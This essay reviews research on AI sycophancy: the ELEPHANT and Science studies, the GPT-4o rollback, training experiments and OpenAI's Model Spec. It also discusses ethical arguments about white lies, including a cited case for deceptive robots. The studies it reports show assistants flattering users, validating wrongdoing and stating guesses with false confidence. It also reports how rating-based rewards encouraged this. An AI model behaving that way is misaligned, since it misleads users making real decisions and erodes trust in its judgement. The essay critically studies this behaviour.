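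AI graders make simpler mistakes too. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes graders that counted sympathy for someone else in the user's story as validation of the user. In *Sweet Talkers*, human scorers judged that GPT-5 Mini had accepted the user's framing in 51% of its first replies to one type of question, but the figure from an AI grader was 97%.

The large gap in validation is therefore good evidence that assistants sound more sympathetic than strangers online, but much weaker evidence that they hide their verdicts. The results from the paired quarrels are harder to attribute to tone, because a kind tone doesn't explain why an assistant would find both people innocent.

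### Assistants also hedge their praise

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, studied which forms of politeness models choose. They first used an experiment by Yoon and colleagues in which a speaker picks one of eight phrases to describe a poem or a cake. Larger models chose much as people do. For example, they picked "It wasn't terrible" for the worst work when the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative. The correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for a small Llama model. Models sometimes softened their descriptions even when the speaker's only goal was to inform.

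Zhao and Hawkins then let 156 people and three models answer in their own words. As the work got better, people hedged less and showed more warmth. The models also became warmer, but they kept hedging even when the work deserved full marks. If an assistant tells a novelist that her excellent descriptions "seem to work fairly well", she may take this as faint praise and cut the descriptions.

Evaluators nevertheless preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons, and in 72% when the speaker's goal was to inform. They were also slightly better at telling which of two replies matched the speaker's true opinion when a model had written them (76%) than when people had (71%). So the hedging did not hide the verdict from onlookers who could compare two replies, but the novelist sees only one and has more at stake. Zhao and Hawkins also suspect that some evaluators picked whichever reply sounded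 nicer.

### A model of polite speech, fitted to AI

Murthy and colleagues used the same choice of eight phrases to estimate which goals seem to shape models' answers. They fitted Yoon and colleagues' equations to answers that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models gave under different instructions and with different amounts of prior reasoning. One estimate, φ, is the balance a speaker wants to project between informing (near 1) and pleasing (near 0).

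With no special instructions, the models leaned towards informing. A small amount of reasoning raised φ by about 0.23, and more reasoning had no further effect. This seems to conflict with ELEPHANT, where assistants were far more indirect than people, but the tasks are very different. A model that must choose between "bad" and "not amazing" can't add reassurance.

Instructions shifted the models much further than the same goals had shifted people. When the prompt asked for an assistant that makes people feel good rather than informing them, all three companies' models moved to a similar pattern. They put a lot of weight on appearing kind (a low projected φ), but little on informing the listener or even on pleasing them. Murthy and colleagues had predicted that this combination would be a sign of sycophancy, but they have not yet tested this on models deliberately trained to flatter.

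A little reasoning made this pattern stronger. Letting an assistant think before it answers the novelist may therefore make it more candid if it is instructed to value candour, but could make it less candid if it is instructed to keep users happy.

### Does it matter how the user asks?

*Sweet Talkers*, a study from September 2026, worded 300 romantic problems in eight ways. It used four grammatical forms, such as a question ("Should I stop feeling this way?") and a command ("Tell me if I should stop feeling this way"), each with a neutral version and one that assumed the user was right. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered all 2,400 prompts, and then the follow-up "Are you sure?"

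The researchers had expected grammar to matter, but it made no systematic difference. The user's assumptions mattered more, at least for GPT-5 Mini. Averaging the human scores across the four forms gives these rates of accepting the user's framing:

| | First reply | After "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, neutral version | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Mini, user assumed to be right | 70% | 95% |
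| Gemini 3 Flash, neutral version | 50% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, user assumed to be right | 51% | 60% |

After the follow-up, GPT-5 Mini offered less reassurance, but it also challenged users less often (17% of replies, down from 22%). Gemini challenged them about 34% of the time in both rounds. Both models had to keep their replies under 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, which left little room to question users' premises. Even so, a novelist who doubts an assistant's praise is unlikely to learn much by asking "Are you sure?"

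### Do people's preferences cause sycophancy?

The usual explanation is that people prefer affirming replies. Cheng and colleagues graded the preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 advice questions in three preference datasets. The preferred replies were more often validating (38% compared with 33%) and indirect (58% compared with 54%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in accepting the user's framing.

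These differences are small compared with the gaps of 50 and 63 points between models and people. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because training can amplify a slight but consistent preference. A more direct test is to compare a model before and after preference training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this with three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. Between learning to predict text and training on preferences, a model also learns from example conversations. These are the average scores on four of ELEPHANT's measures, as the percentage of replies that the grader called sycophantic:

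| Model | After text prediction | After example conversations | After preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% |

Nearly all of the increase came before preference training. Yang and colleagues also ran two other tests of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. For OLMo, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

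Murthy and colleagues found something similar. They trained two small models on two preference datasets, using two training methods. The dataset had some effect, and the one built to reward truthfulness and following instructions produced more informative models than the one built around helpfulness and harmlessness. But the differences between the two starting models persisted throughout training, and most of the change came in the first quarter.

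This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger AI models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, and an assistant can learn to flatter by copying another assistant that learned it from people's ratings. Yang and colleagues can't trace this influence, because the companies behind the larger models don't publish their full training methods.

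### The GPT-4o rollback

In one well-known case, user feedback almost certainly made an assistant more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

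The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect. Some expert testers had raised concerns about how the model communicated, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because its other results, including a small trial with users, looked good.

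OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much harm the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did by themselves. The problem also predates the episode. Cheng and colleagues tested a GPT-4o release from November 2024 and found that it validated people asking for advice 56 percentage points more often than humans did.

### What happens when developers train for warmth?

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher studied a more deliberate cause in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a later version of which appeared in *Nature*. They trained models on ordinary replies rewritten in a warmer style. The rewriting instructions were to express empathy, reassure users, validate their feelings and sound like a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail. The models still became less accurate and more sycophantic.

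This is worrying because the instructions called for a kind manner without any change to the facts, as an honest friend would manage, yet the models seem to have learned more than the manner. One plausible reason is that warmth and agreement often go together in ordinary human writing, so a model that learns one picks up some of the other. But the instructions called for validation as well as warmth, so the result doesn't show that every kind of friendliness has this effect. An assistant could say "I'm sorry, I know how much work this was" without validating anything about the book.

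### Are assistants "polite liars"?

Bentley DeVilling makes a broader accusation in *The Polite Liar*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Raters prefer confident, complete answers to "I don't know."
2. Training on their ratings therefore rewards sounding reliable, whether or not the model has any evidence.
3. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.
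4. So the training produces bullshit, even if the model has no intentions at all.

In DeVilling's example, a user asks when a package will arrive, and a model with no access to tracking data replies that it should take three to five business days. He adds that well-calibrated models can mislead people too. A model might be 70% sure of each answer and right 70% of the time, but if it states every answer flatly, users can't tell that 30% are wrong.

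The point about calibration is good and applies to "Publishers will love this" as much as to packages. The first premise, DeVilling's claim that raters penalise hedging, is less secure, because Cheng and colleagues found that preferred replies were slightly *more* indirect. Both could be right if people want definite facts and gentle advice. In that case, an assistant trained on their ratings would be overconfident about delivery dates and vague about whether to resign, the opposite of what the novelist needs.

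The second premise is too sweeping, because some rewards do depend on accuracy. OpenAI's account of the rollback describes one reward that restrained sycophancy and another that encouraged it. A written instruction can also make models much less sycophantic, which would be surprising if they were simply indifferent to truth.

### Which remedies worked?

Cheng and colleagues tried several remedies on ELEPHANT, with mixed results. Telling a model to be less validating removed nearly all affirmation, even when it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't help much, because models tended to apply the instruction to everything or to nothing.

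On the Reddit posts where the writer was at fault, rewriting the user's message in the third person cut GPT-4o's excess validation from 76 points to 32 but slightly increased its acceptance of the user's framing. The novelist could try something similar by asking what is wrong with "this writer's" chapters.

Retraining worked better for tone than for substance. The researchers trained a small Llama model on pairs of replies in which the preferred one affirmed the user only where people had done so. The model's excess validation on advice requests fell from 59 points to slightly below zero, so preference training with carefully chosen preferences can reduce sycophancy. But it barely changed how often the model accepted users' framing.

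After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised changes to its training methods and to the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives. Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that such instructions can make a large difference in current models. They compared the usual behaviour with an instruction to put accuracy first, and with a longer one that also asked for proportionate warmth. "Cold" here means that the reply ignored or misrepresented what the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices:

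| | Usual behaviour | Accuracy first | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | 64% | 7% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | 5% | 42% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, cold | 1% | 15% | at most 1% |

The instruction that asked for both removed more than half of the sycophancy without making either model colder. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote it with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well in other conversations. It also left more sycophancy than the accuracy instruction did. For someone about to give up a salary, a cold answer would be a smaller mistake than a sycophantic one.

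## What does an affirming assistant do to the people who use it?

A sycophantic answer is a worse mistake than a cold one only if it changes what people believe or do. The novelist might discount an assistant's praise, as people often discount praise from their parents. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They compared models' advice with people's, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

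The experiments are about quarrels rather than novels. The article also uses a narrower measure than ELEPHANT does, counting how often replies explicitly endorse what the user has done or plans to do. "You're right to resign" would count, but "This must be an exciting time" wouldn't.

### What "49% more often" means

The article says that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the underlying figures show a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests that ELEPHANT also uses, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the 11 models about 87%, which is 48 points more and more than twice as often. A 49% increase over the human rate would have taken the models only to 58%. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated the figure as a ratio and reported that a model is "49 percent more likely" than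 a human to affirm the user's view.

The headline number may be an average of three results. The first is the 48-point gap. The second is from Reddit posts where other readers had blamed the writer; model replies cleared the writer of fault 51% of the time. The third is from 6,560 statements about dubious actions, such as pasting an old supervisor's signature onto some work. Model replies endorsed 47% of these, but there were no human replies to compare them with.

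These rates also leave out every reply that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which was most of them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the full counts for the advice requests in a preprint with the same title. Putting the missing replies back gives these shares:

| The reply... | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| explicitly endorses the action | 12% | 25% |
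| explicitly rejects it | 19% | 3% |
| does neither | 68% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but the larger difference is that they hardly ever objected. A novelist who asks one of them about resigning is more likely to get a page of budgeting tips that never includes "I wouldn't do it yet" than to be told "What a great plan!" ELEPHANT tested the same 11 models, all of which are now old.

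### Being told "You're not in the wrong"

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four family disputes taken from Reddit. In one, a man at his brother's house for Christmas tells his family that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Reddit readers had blamed the man, but GPT-4o had sided with him. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what he did. In the third experiment, people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an approving or disapproving assistant.

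Afterwards, they rated how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much the approving replies shifted these ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the disapproving ones:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
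| Imagined dispute, supposed author also varied (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. These messages were the study's closest measure of behaviour, and the researchers did not check whether people with real conflicts later apologised to anyone.

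Participants liked being told they were right. They rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher for quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more willing to use the assistant again. They also trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and its morality 6% to 9% more.

In the second experiment, approval affected people's judgement about equally whether they were told that a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more. In the live chats, about as many people spontaneously described the approving assistant as objective or unbiased (7%) as the disapproving one (8%), although the researchers had fixed both verdicts in advance.

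### Friendly wording made little difference

The first experiment is the most useful for deciding whether softening is harmful because it varied tone separately from the verdict. Each dispute had four possible replies, which either approved or disapproved in a neutral or friendly tone. The friendly, disapproving reply to the man at Christmas began "Hey there", included the sentence "Honestly, I do think you were in the wrong", and added that he probably hadn't meant to upset anyone.

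Friendliness had no significant effect on how right people felt or on whether they wanted to repair the relationship. In the preprint, making disapproving replies friendlier raised people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.15 points (95% interval −0.16 to 0.47) and their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43). The intervals allow for a modest effect in either direction, but not one close to the two-point difference between approval and disapproval.

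In the live chats, both assistants had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, so the difference between them can't be due to one being nicer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to fix the problem. It also follows that an assistant can stay friendly and still avoid the harm they measured.

The experiment tested only one kind of softening. Its friendly replies still said plainly who was in the wrong, so it can't show what happens when an assistant hedges so much that the user can't tell what its verdict is. The experiment also fixed what the assistant would say, but earlier work found that training a model to be warmer can change its answers as well as its tone. A developer who asks for a friendlier assistant may therefore also get one that approves of users' behavior more often.

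### What would a neutral assistant have done?

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, with no neutral condition. In the live chats, the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user described. Some of the one-point difference may therefore come from people who felt worse after an assistant condemned them. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

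The live chats also can't show that approval made people's judgements less accurate. The researchers had looked for conflicts in which either side could have a point, so the disapproving assistant may have been wrong about as often as the approving one. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because there the approving reply contradicted what most readers thought. The approving assistant was realistic in how often it endorsed users, though, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations.

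A later set of studies did include a neutral assistant. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either an agreeing assistant or an impartial one. After one conversation, those who had talked to the agreeing assistant were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at considering that person's perspective. This doesn't contradict the *Science* article, because someone can feel more justified without blaming anyone else. But it does suggest that an assistant's approval appears to have a larger effect when compared with condemnation than with a neutral response.

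Shaoshuai Meng raised a different objection, to the comparison with human advice, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the methods and their interpretation. Meng also calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences. That is less certain now that Yang and colleagues have found that most of the increase in sycophancy in small models occurs before that stage.

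The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, is mostly about which people to compare assistants with. They argue that this depends on the assistant's intended role, and that users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the dispute, and a second group of online workers gave similar results. They say it is an open question whether friends and family would differ from the models more or less than strangers do. A novelist's husband might praise the plan to resign more warmly than a stranger would, or object sooner because he pays half the rent. The answer would change the 48-point gap, but not the results of the experiments.

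### Does it help to say nothing?

An assistant can avoid both approval and disapproval by telling the novelist that the decision is theirs. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, tested this with 31 people in Korea. Each of them discussed three moral dilemmas with GPT-4o, such as whether to tell a friend before her wedding that her fiancé has been unfaithful. The assistant used a different style for each dilemma:

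- Active agreement praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative.
- Withheld challenge avoided any judgement and said things like "whatever you choose is valid".
- The balanced style gave the advantages and disadvantages of each option and asked whether the participant had considered both sides.

Participants rated their confidence in their choice from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Confidence rose by 9.0 points after active agreement, 8.4 after withheld challenge and 4.7 after balanced replies. Withholding a challenge raised confidence almost as much as active agreement did, perhaps partly because telling someone "Whatever you choose is valid" is a kind of endorsement.

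In interviews, most participants said the assistant's refusal to judge felt insincere, but some took its silence as approval. The clearer reply to the novelist also included "That's your decision, of course", but this came after a plain statement that the chapters weren't ready. The assistant in Ryu and colleagues' study offered little beyond remarks like "That's your decision".

Participants described themselves as more open-minded after the balanced conversations. On the questions about dogmatism, where a higher score means less dogmatic, they averaged 5.18 out of 7, compared with 4.09 after the assistant actively agreed and 4.29 after it withheld challenge. These differences were statistically significant, but the balanced assistant had just asked people to consider both sides, so some of them may only have been reporting that they had considered them.

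With only 31 participants, the study could detect only fairly large effects, although having each person try all three styles added some precision. The differences in open-mindedness were large enough to detect, but the main text reports no statistical test for the gap in confidence, so the difference between 9.0 and 4.7 is promising but tentative. Participants changed their choice in three of 93 sessions (3.2%), far too few to tell whether one style changes more minds than another. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so participants' choices had no consequences for them. The interviews are probably the most valuable part. One participant said that after some agreement from the assistant "there was no need to talk anymore", and several others felt finished before they had considered the alternative.

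Some people said they would welcome validation once they had made up their minds, but preferred to be challenged while they were still unsure. The novelist may sound decided when they say "I'm resigning!" but ask "Is it good?" because they are still unsure.

### Gushing agreement and quiet agreement

Users can sometimes tell when an assistant is flattering them. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that began with a neutral overview. It then either shifted to the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. The researchers also varied whether it praised the user ("That's an excellent point!") or kept to a plain, professional style. These are the average ratings of how authentic the assistant seemed, out of seven:

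| | Shifted to the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Plain style | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Praise combined with agreement made people suspicious. One participant compared the assistant to a "yes man", and 26 expressed some kind of scepticism about it. Agreement in a plain style made people more trusting. One man noticed that the assistant agreed with him but thought this was because his arguments were good. By this logic, a dry "The manuscript is ready for submission" is more likely to mislead the novelist than "It's wonderful! Publishers will fight over this!"

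The Christmas dispute experiment weakly suggests the same pattern. In the preprint's figures, friendly wording raised people's moral trust in a disapproving reply by about 0.4 points and lowered their trust in an approving one by about 0.2. So warmth may be more believable when it comes with criticism. Participants in Sun and Wang's study also liked an assistant that praised them while presenting both sides. One said it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

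Overall, people in the *Science* experiments trusted the approving assistants more, which seems to conflict with Sun and Wang's results for praise. A likely reason is that Sun and Wang's participants saw the assistant start out balanced and then adopt their view, whereas those in the *Science* experiments used approving assistants that took their side from the beginning.

The differences in authenticity are small, about half a point or less, and the evidence that they depend on tone is not strong (p = 0.033). Participants barely noticed the difference in praise, rating the two styles 4.97 and 4.81 for being complimentary. The plain style was also more formal, so formality could explain part of the result. Sun and Wang found no overall change in opinions about self-driving cars. After talking to the plain, agreeing assistant, 73% of people kept or strengthened their initial view, compared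 with 57% after talking to the plain, balanced one, but the average shift was no larger.

An assistant can agree with someone without praising them or stating an opinion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers from examples that a chatbot supplied. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to choose examples that fitted the user's guess, and users' average confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds. For the novelist, the equivalent would be a list of authors who quit their jobs and became famous that left out those who went back to work.

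### After three weeks

Almost all of this evidence comes from studies of single, short conversations. Sun and Wang's participants chatted for about six minutes. People talk to assistants for months, and the effects could fade as users learn to discount the praise or grow as they come to depend on it.

The main exception is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 people in the United States. Every other day, three groups discussed a personal matter with an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, while a fourth group used no assistant. All three assistants had the same instructions about tone, so this experiment also tests agreement rather than friendliness.

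People who used the agreeing assistant felt more understood by it from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the assistant remembered nothing between conversations. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family. They became more certain of their views than people whose assistant challenged them, but no more certain than people who used the neutral assistant. Their intellectual humility didn't change.

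People with the agreeing assistant were less satisfied with their social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with others. They felt no less understood by the people in their lives than the neutral group did. But they felt almost as understood by the AI as by those people, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think the smaller gap made ordinary conversations seem less rewarding. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but can't prove it, and the 0.19-point difference in satisfaction would be hard for any one person to notice.

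A related experiment suggests how this might begin. In it, 592 people discussed a personal problem once with either an agreeing or a neutral assistant. Those who talked to the agreeing assistant expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take slightly more effort, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further. The novelist might therefore never ask the friend who would have pointed out that the characters all sound alike.

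In another of these studies, 500 people tried all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. A novelist who picks an assistant by how pleasant the first few chats are may well end up with the one least likely to criticize the dialogue.

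## Should an assistant follow a stricter rule than a friend?

Many people would forgive a friend who lies by praising an amateur's poem they dislike. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, bans even the small lies that people tell to cheer each other up. Other developers may set different rules.

### OpenAI's ban on white lies

By default, an OpenAI model should not mislead anyone, and only an explicit instruction can override this rule. The rule prohibits both making untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth", which OpenAI calls lying by omission. This is stricter than the traditional definition of lying, under which silence is usually not a lie. An assistant that praised the novelist's descriptions but deliberately kept quiet about the plot would break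 the rule.

The assistant may exchange pleasantries. It may answer "How are you?" naturally, as long as this isn't likely to make the user think it is human.

In OpenAI's example of a forbidden white lie, a user has cheated on a girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive them. The rejected reply is "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry." In the approved reply, the assistant offers sympathy, admits that it can't predict what she will do, and suggests talking about how people rebuild trust. The rejected prediction might come true, but the assistant knows nothing about the girlfriend, so it has no basis for "I'm sure". The approved reply is still gentle, referring to "a situation where trust has been compromised" without mentioning who compromised it, but this can't mislead a user who has just confessed.

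OpenAI has a separate rule against sycophancy, under which the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". One example is a haiku about eating a McRib, fries and a McFlurry in a hotel room. OpenAI rejects a cheerful reply because it doesn't point out that the poem lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply mentions this, adds that it is "perfectly fine for a modern haiku", and suggests a sensory detail such as the warmth of the fries.

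The approved reply is also rather flattering, with praise in four of its seven sentences. It describes "solitude and comfort" in a fast-food order and introduces its advice with "If I were to suggest anything". Both replies give nearly the same verdict, calling the poem evocative and comparing it to a snapshot. The main difference is a fact about syllables that the poet may already have known. The example therefore shows how to avoid withholding a fact, but not how to avoid praising too much. That hardly matters for a joke about a McRib, but a novelist who received the same balance of praise and criticism would probably take it as approval.

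In another example under OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, a user shares a definition of the US electoral college and says it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI labels the reply "I think it's a great definition! I wouldn't change a thing" sycophantic even though it contradicts the user, so the rule covers excessive praise as well as agreement.

These quotations come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two later versions. The update of 18 December 2025 added principles for teenage users, and the update of 18 August 2026 clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false premises. Neither entry mentions white lies.

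OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the rule against lying can conflict with the instruction to be warm. It says the assistant should be polite without telling white lies "that could amount to sycophancy" and be against the user's interest. The rule contains no exception for harmless white lies, though someone could read this wording as permitting them.

Models don't always follow the document. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the document's text-only rules. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. Another OpenAI model graded the responses, and Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. The scores also cover every kind of rule, so they don't show how often the models tell white lies.

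### Honest or truthful?

The idea that machines should meet a higher standard than people is older than ChatGPT. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes honest systems, which say only what they believe, from truthful systems, which say only what is true. It favors truthfulness as the goal for developers because outsiders can check a statement without establishing what a model believes.

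A truthfulness standard also rules out false statements that an assistant sincerely believes, which an honesty standard would allow. If developers reward an honest system for saying something false, the system has an incentive to start believing it, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". For example, an assistant that earned high ratings by encouraging novelists might come to rate every manuscript highly, and its praise would then be sincere but useless to them.

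Because no system can be right about everything, "Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. "I'm sure she'll forgive you" and "Publishers will fight over this" would both fail this standard, without proof that the assistant meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed. "It's wonderful" is harder to judge because there is no agreed fact to check it against. Five paragraphs praising only a manuscript's descriptions would pass if the praise were true.

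Evans and colleagues give two main reasons for holding AI to a stricter standard than people:

- The usual ways of holding liars to account don't work well. Penalties often depend on an intention to deceive, and a court can hold a lying employee personally liable but not a language model.
- High standards should cost less. AI systems may be able to meet them more consistently than people can, their freedom to lie matters less, and developers can automate much of the checking.

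The second reason leaves out what users lose. A ban on white lies takes very little from an assistant, but it denies reassurance to a hobby writer who only wanted to hear "Lovely!" Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the effects of false praise from an assistant.

Evans and colleagues also worry about who would decide what is true, since a government could use that power for censorship or propaganda. They therefore want rules that stop blatant untruths without forcing every system to hold the same views. Similarly, a company that fixed one standard for good fiction could push many novelists towards the same kind of book.

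### Reasons not to say false things

Evans and colleagues warn that one system could tell personalised lies to millions of people. But scale alone doesn't make white lies wrong, because it multiplies their benefits as well as their harms.

Scale matters more because an assistant can't judge as well as a friend when a white lie is harmless. The friend knows that the Sunday writer doesn't plan to quit their job. An assistant follows much the same policy with everyone, and many users never mention what depends on the answer. Suppose a million people show it weak work, and 1% of them are about to risk something important on it. If the assistant tells them all kind lies, it gives 990,000 people a pleasant moment and misleads 10,000 about a serious decision. Someone could still think this a fair exchange, but those 10,000 would have good reason to object.

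An assistant's errors also reach many people at once. Suppose each of five friends has an even chance of lying about the novelist's chapters. If they decide independently, the chance that all five lie is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if all five paste the chapters into the same assistant and pass on its opinion, and there is an even chance that it flatters everybody, the chance of five false compliments rises to 50%, and they will look like five separate opinions.

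A company also couldn't easily hide a policy of allowing white lies. Sidgwick thought a lie might be right in private even if it would be wrong to recommend it openly, but a habit that millions of people encounter doesn't stay private. And a policy that depended on secrecy would fail Bok's publicity test.

The assistant's role gives users another reason to expect the truth. A novelist who asks a friend "Is it good?" over dinner may partly want company, but one who asks an assistant between questions about literary agents and cover letters almost certainly wants an assessment and is entitled to rely on it. This argument is weaker for someone who opens the assistant because they feel lonely, but even then, comfort doesn't seem to require a false opinion of their writing.

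In Goffman's account, people protect one another's face partly because they need others to protect theirs. A friend who criticises the novel risks straining the friendship and perhaps receiving harsh criticism of their own work in return. An assistant has no such friendship to protect, so it can't excuse a lie by pointing to what it would lose by being honest. This removes a common motive, since many everyday white lies serve the person who tells them. But a lie could still spare the novelist's feelings, and the lack of reciprocity doesn't by itself show that such a lie is wrong.

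### Reasons not to praise too much

Without a shared history, a user can misread an assistant's feedback even when every word of it is true. A novelist who has known a friend for ten years may know that "not bad" is the friend's highest praise. A new user doesn't know an assistant's habits this well, and those habits may change with the next software update, as ChatGPT's did in April 2025. If the assistant praises a novel's descriptions, that could mean that the rest is weak, or that the assistant praises everyone's descriptions.

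A published rule could partly make up for this. Gotzner and Scontras's results suggest that an assistant known to stand by what it implies could use mild wording and still be understood. But the assistant would have to deserve that reputation, and few users are likely to have read OpenAI's rules.

An assistant gains nothing from complimenting a user, but the company that makes it might profit. Companies generally benefit when users come back, and Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to an assistant that had taken their side. A company that kept whichever version users returned to most could therefore end up with one that flatters them, even if nobody had decided that it should. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that training on feedback such as clicks could produce falsehoods "perhaps even without developers knowing about it".

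OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. That commitment is welcome, but the GPT-4o update shows that a reward based on users' ratings can encourage flattery whatever the company intends. The commercial motive can also favour honesty, since a business that loses money by relying on an assistant's flattering forecast may switch to another provider.

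Users may not take this motive into account. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) includes a study in which 302 participants considered AI either complying with moral rules or making moral decisions. AI's lack of ulterior motives was mentioned by 35% of those considering moral compliance and 18% of those considering moral decisions. The study wasn't about praise, but a novelist who thinks this way might trust a compliment from an assistant more than the same compliment from an editor looking for work.

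Finally, the novelist learns little even from true praise if the assistant would probably have praised a weak manuscript too. Suppose one manuscript in five is good, and an assistant finds something to call "vivid" in 95% of the good ones and 90% of the weak ones. Even if the word is accurate each time, hearing it raises the chance that a manuscript is good only from 20% to 21%. If the assistant said it about only 10% of the weak ones, the chance would rise to 70%.

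These three arguments count against a habit of praising rather than against any particular compliment. A ban on false statements would not prevent that habit.

### The case for machines that tell white lies

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell defend the opposite view in a 2017 book chapter, *White Lies and Silver Tongues*. They explained it in an interview with Gizmodo, and their argument runs roughly like this:

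1. People keep groups together partly through small deceptions, such as feigning interest in a colleague's football team.
2. A compliment on a haircut makes someone feel that they belong, whether or not the speaker likes the haircut.
3. Robots that work closely with people, for example as nurses or guides, will need to take part in this.
4. So they need to be able to deceive people in socially useful ways.

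They add that a strict ban on lying could be dangerous. If a murderer asks a robot where his intended victim is, a truthful robot can only stay silent, while one that can lie could send him the wrong way. This is a good objection to an absolute ban, but it gives little support to false compliments about something like a bad haircut, where no one is in danger.

The second premise is more relevant to the novelist. The speaker's opinion of the haircut may not matter, but the compliment works because it shows that a colleague noticed and cares. It is doubtful whether a machine's compliment can show this. A machine can also remark on the haircut truthfully by saying "You've changed your hair!"

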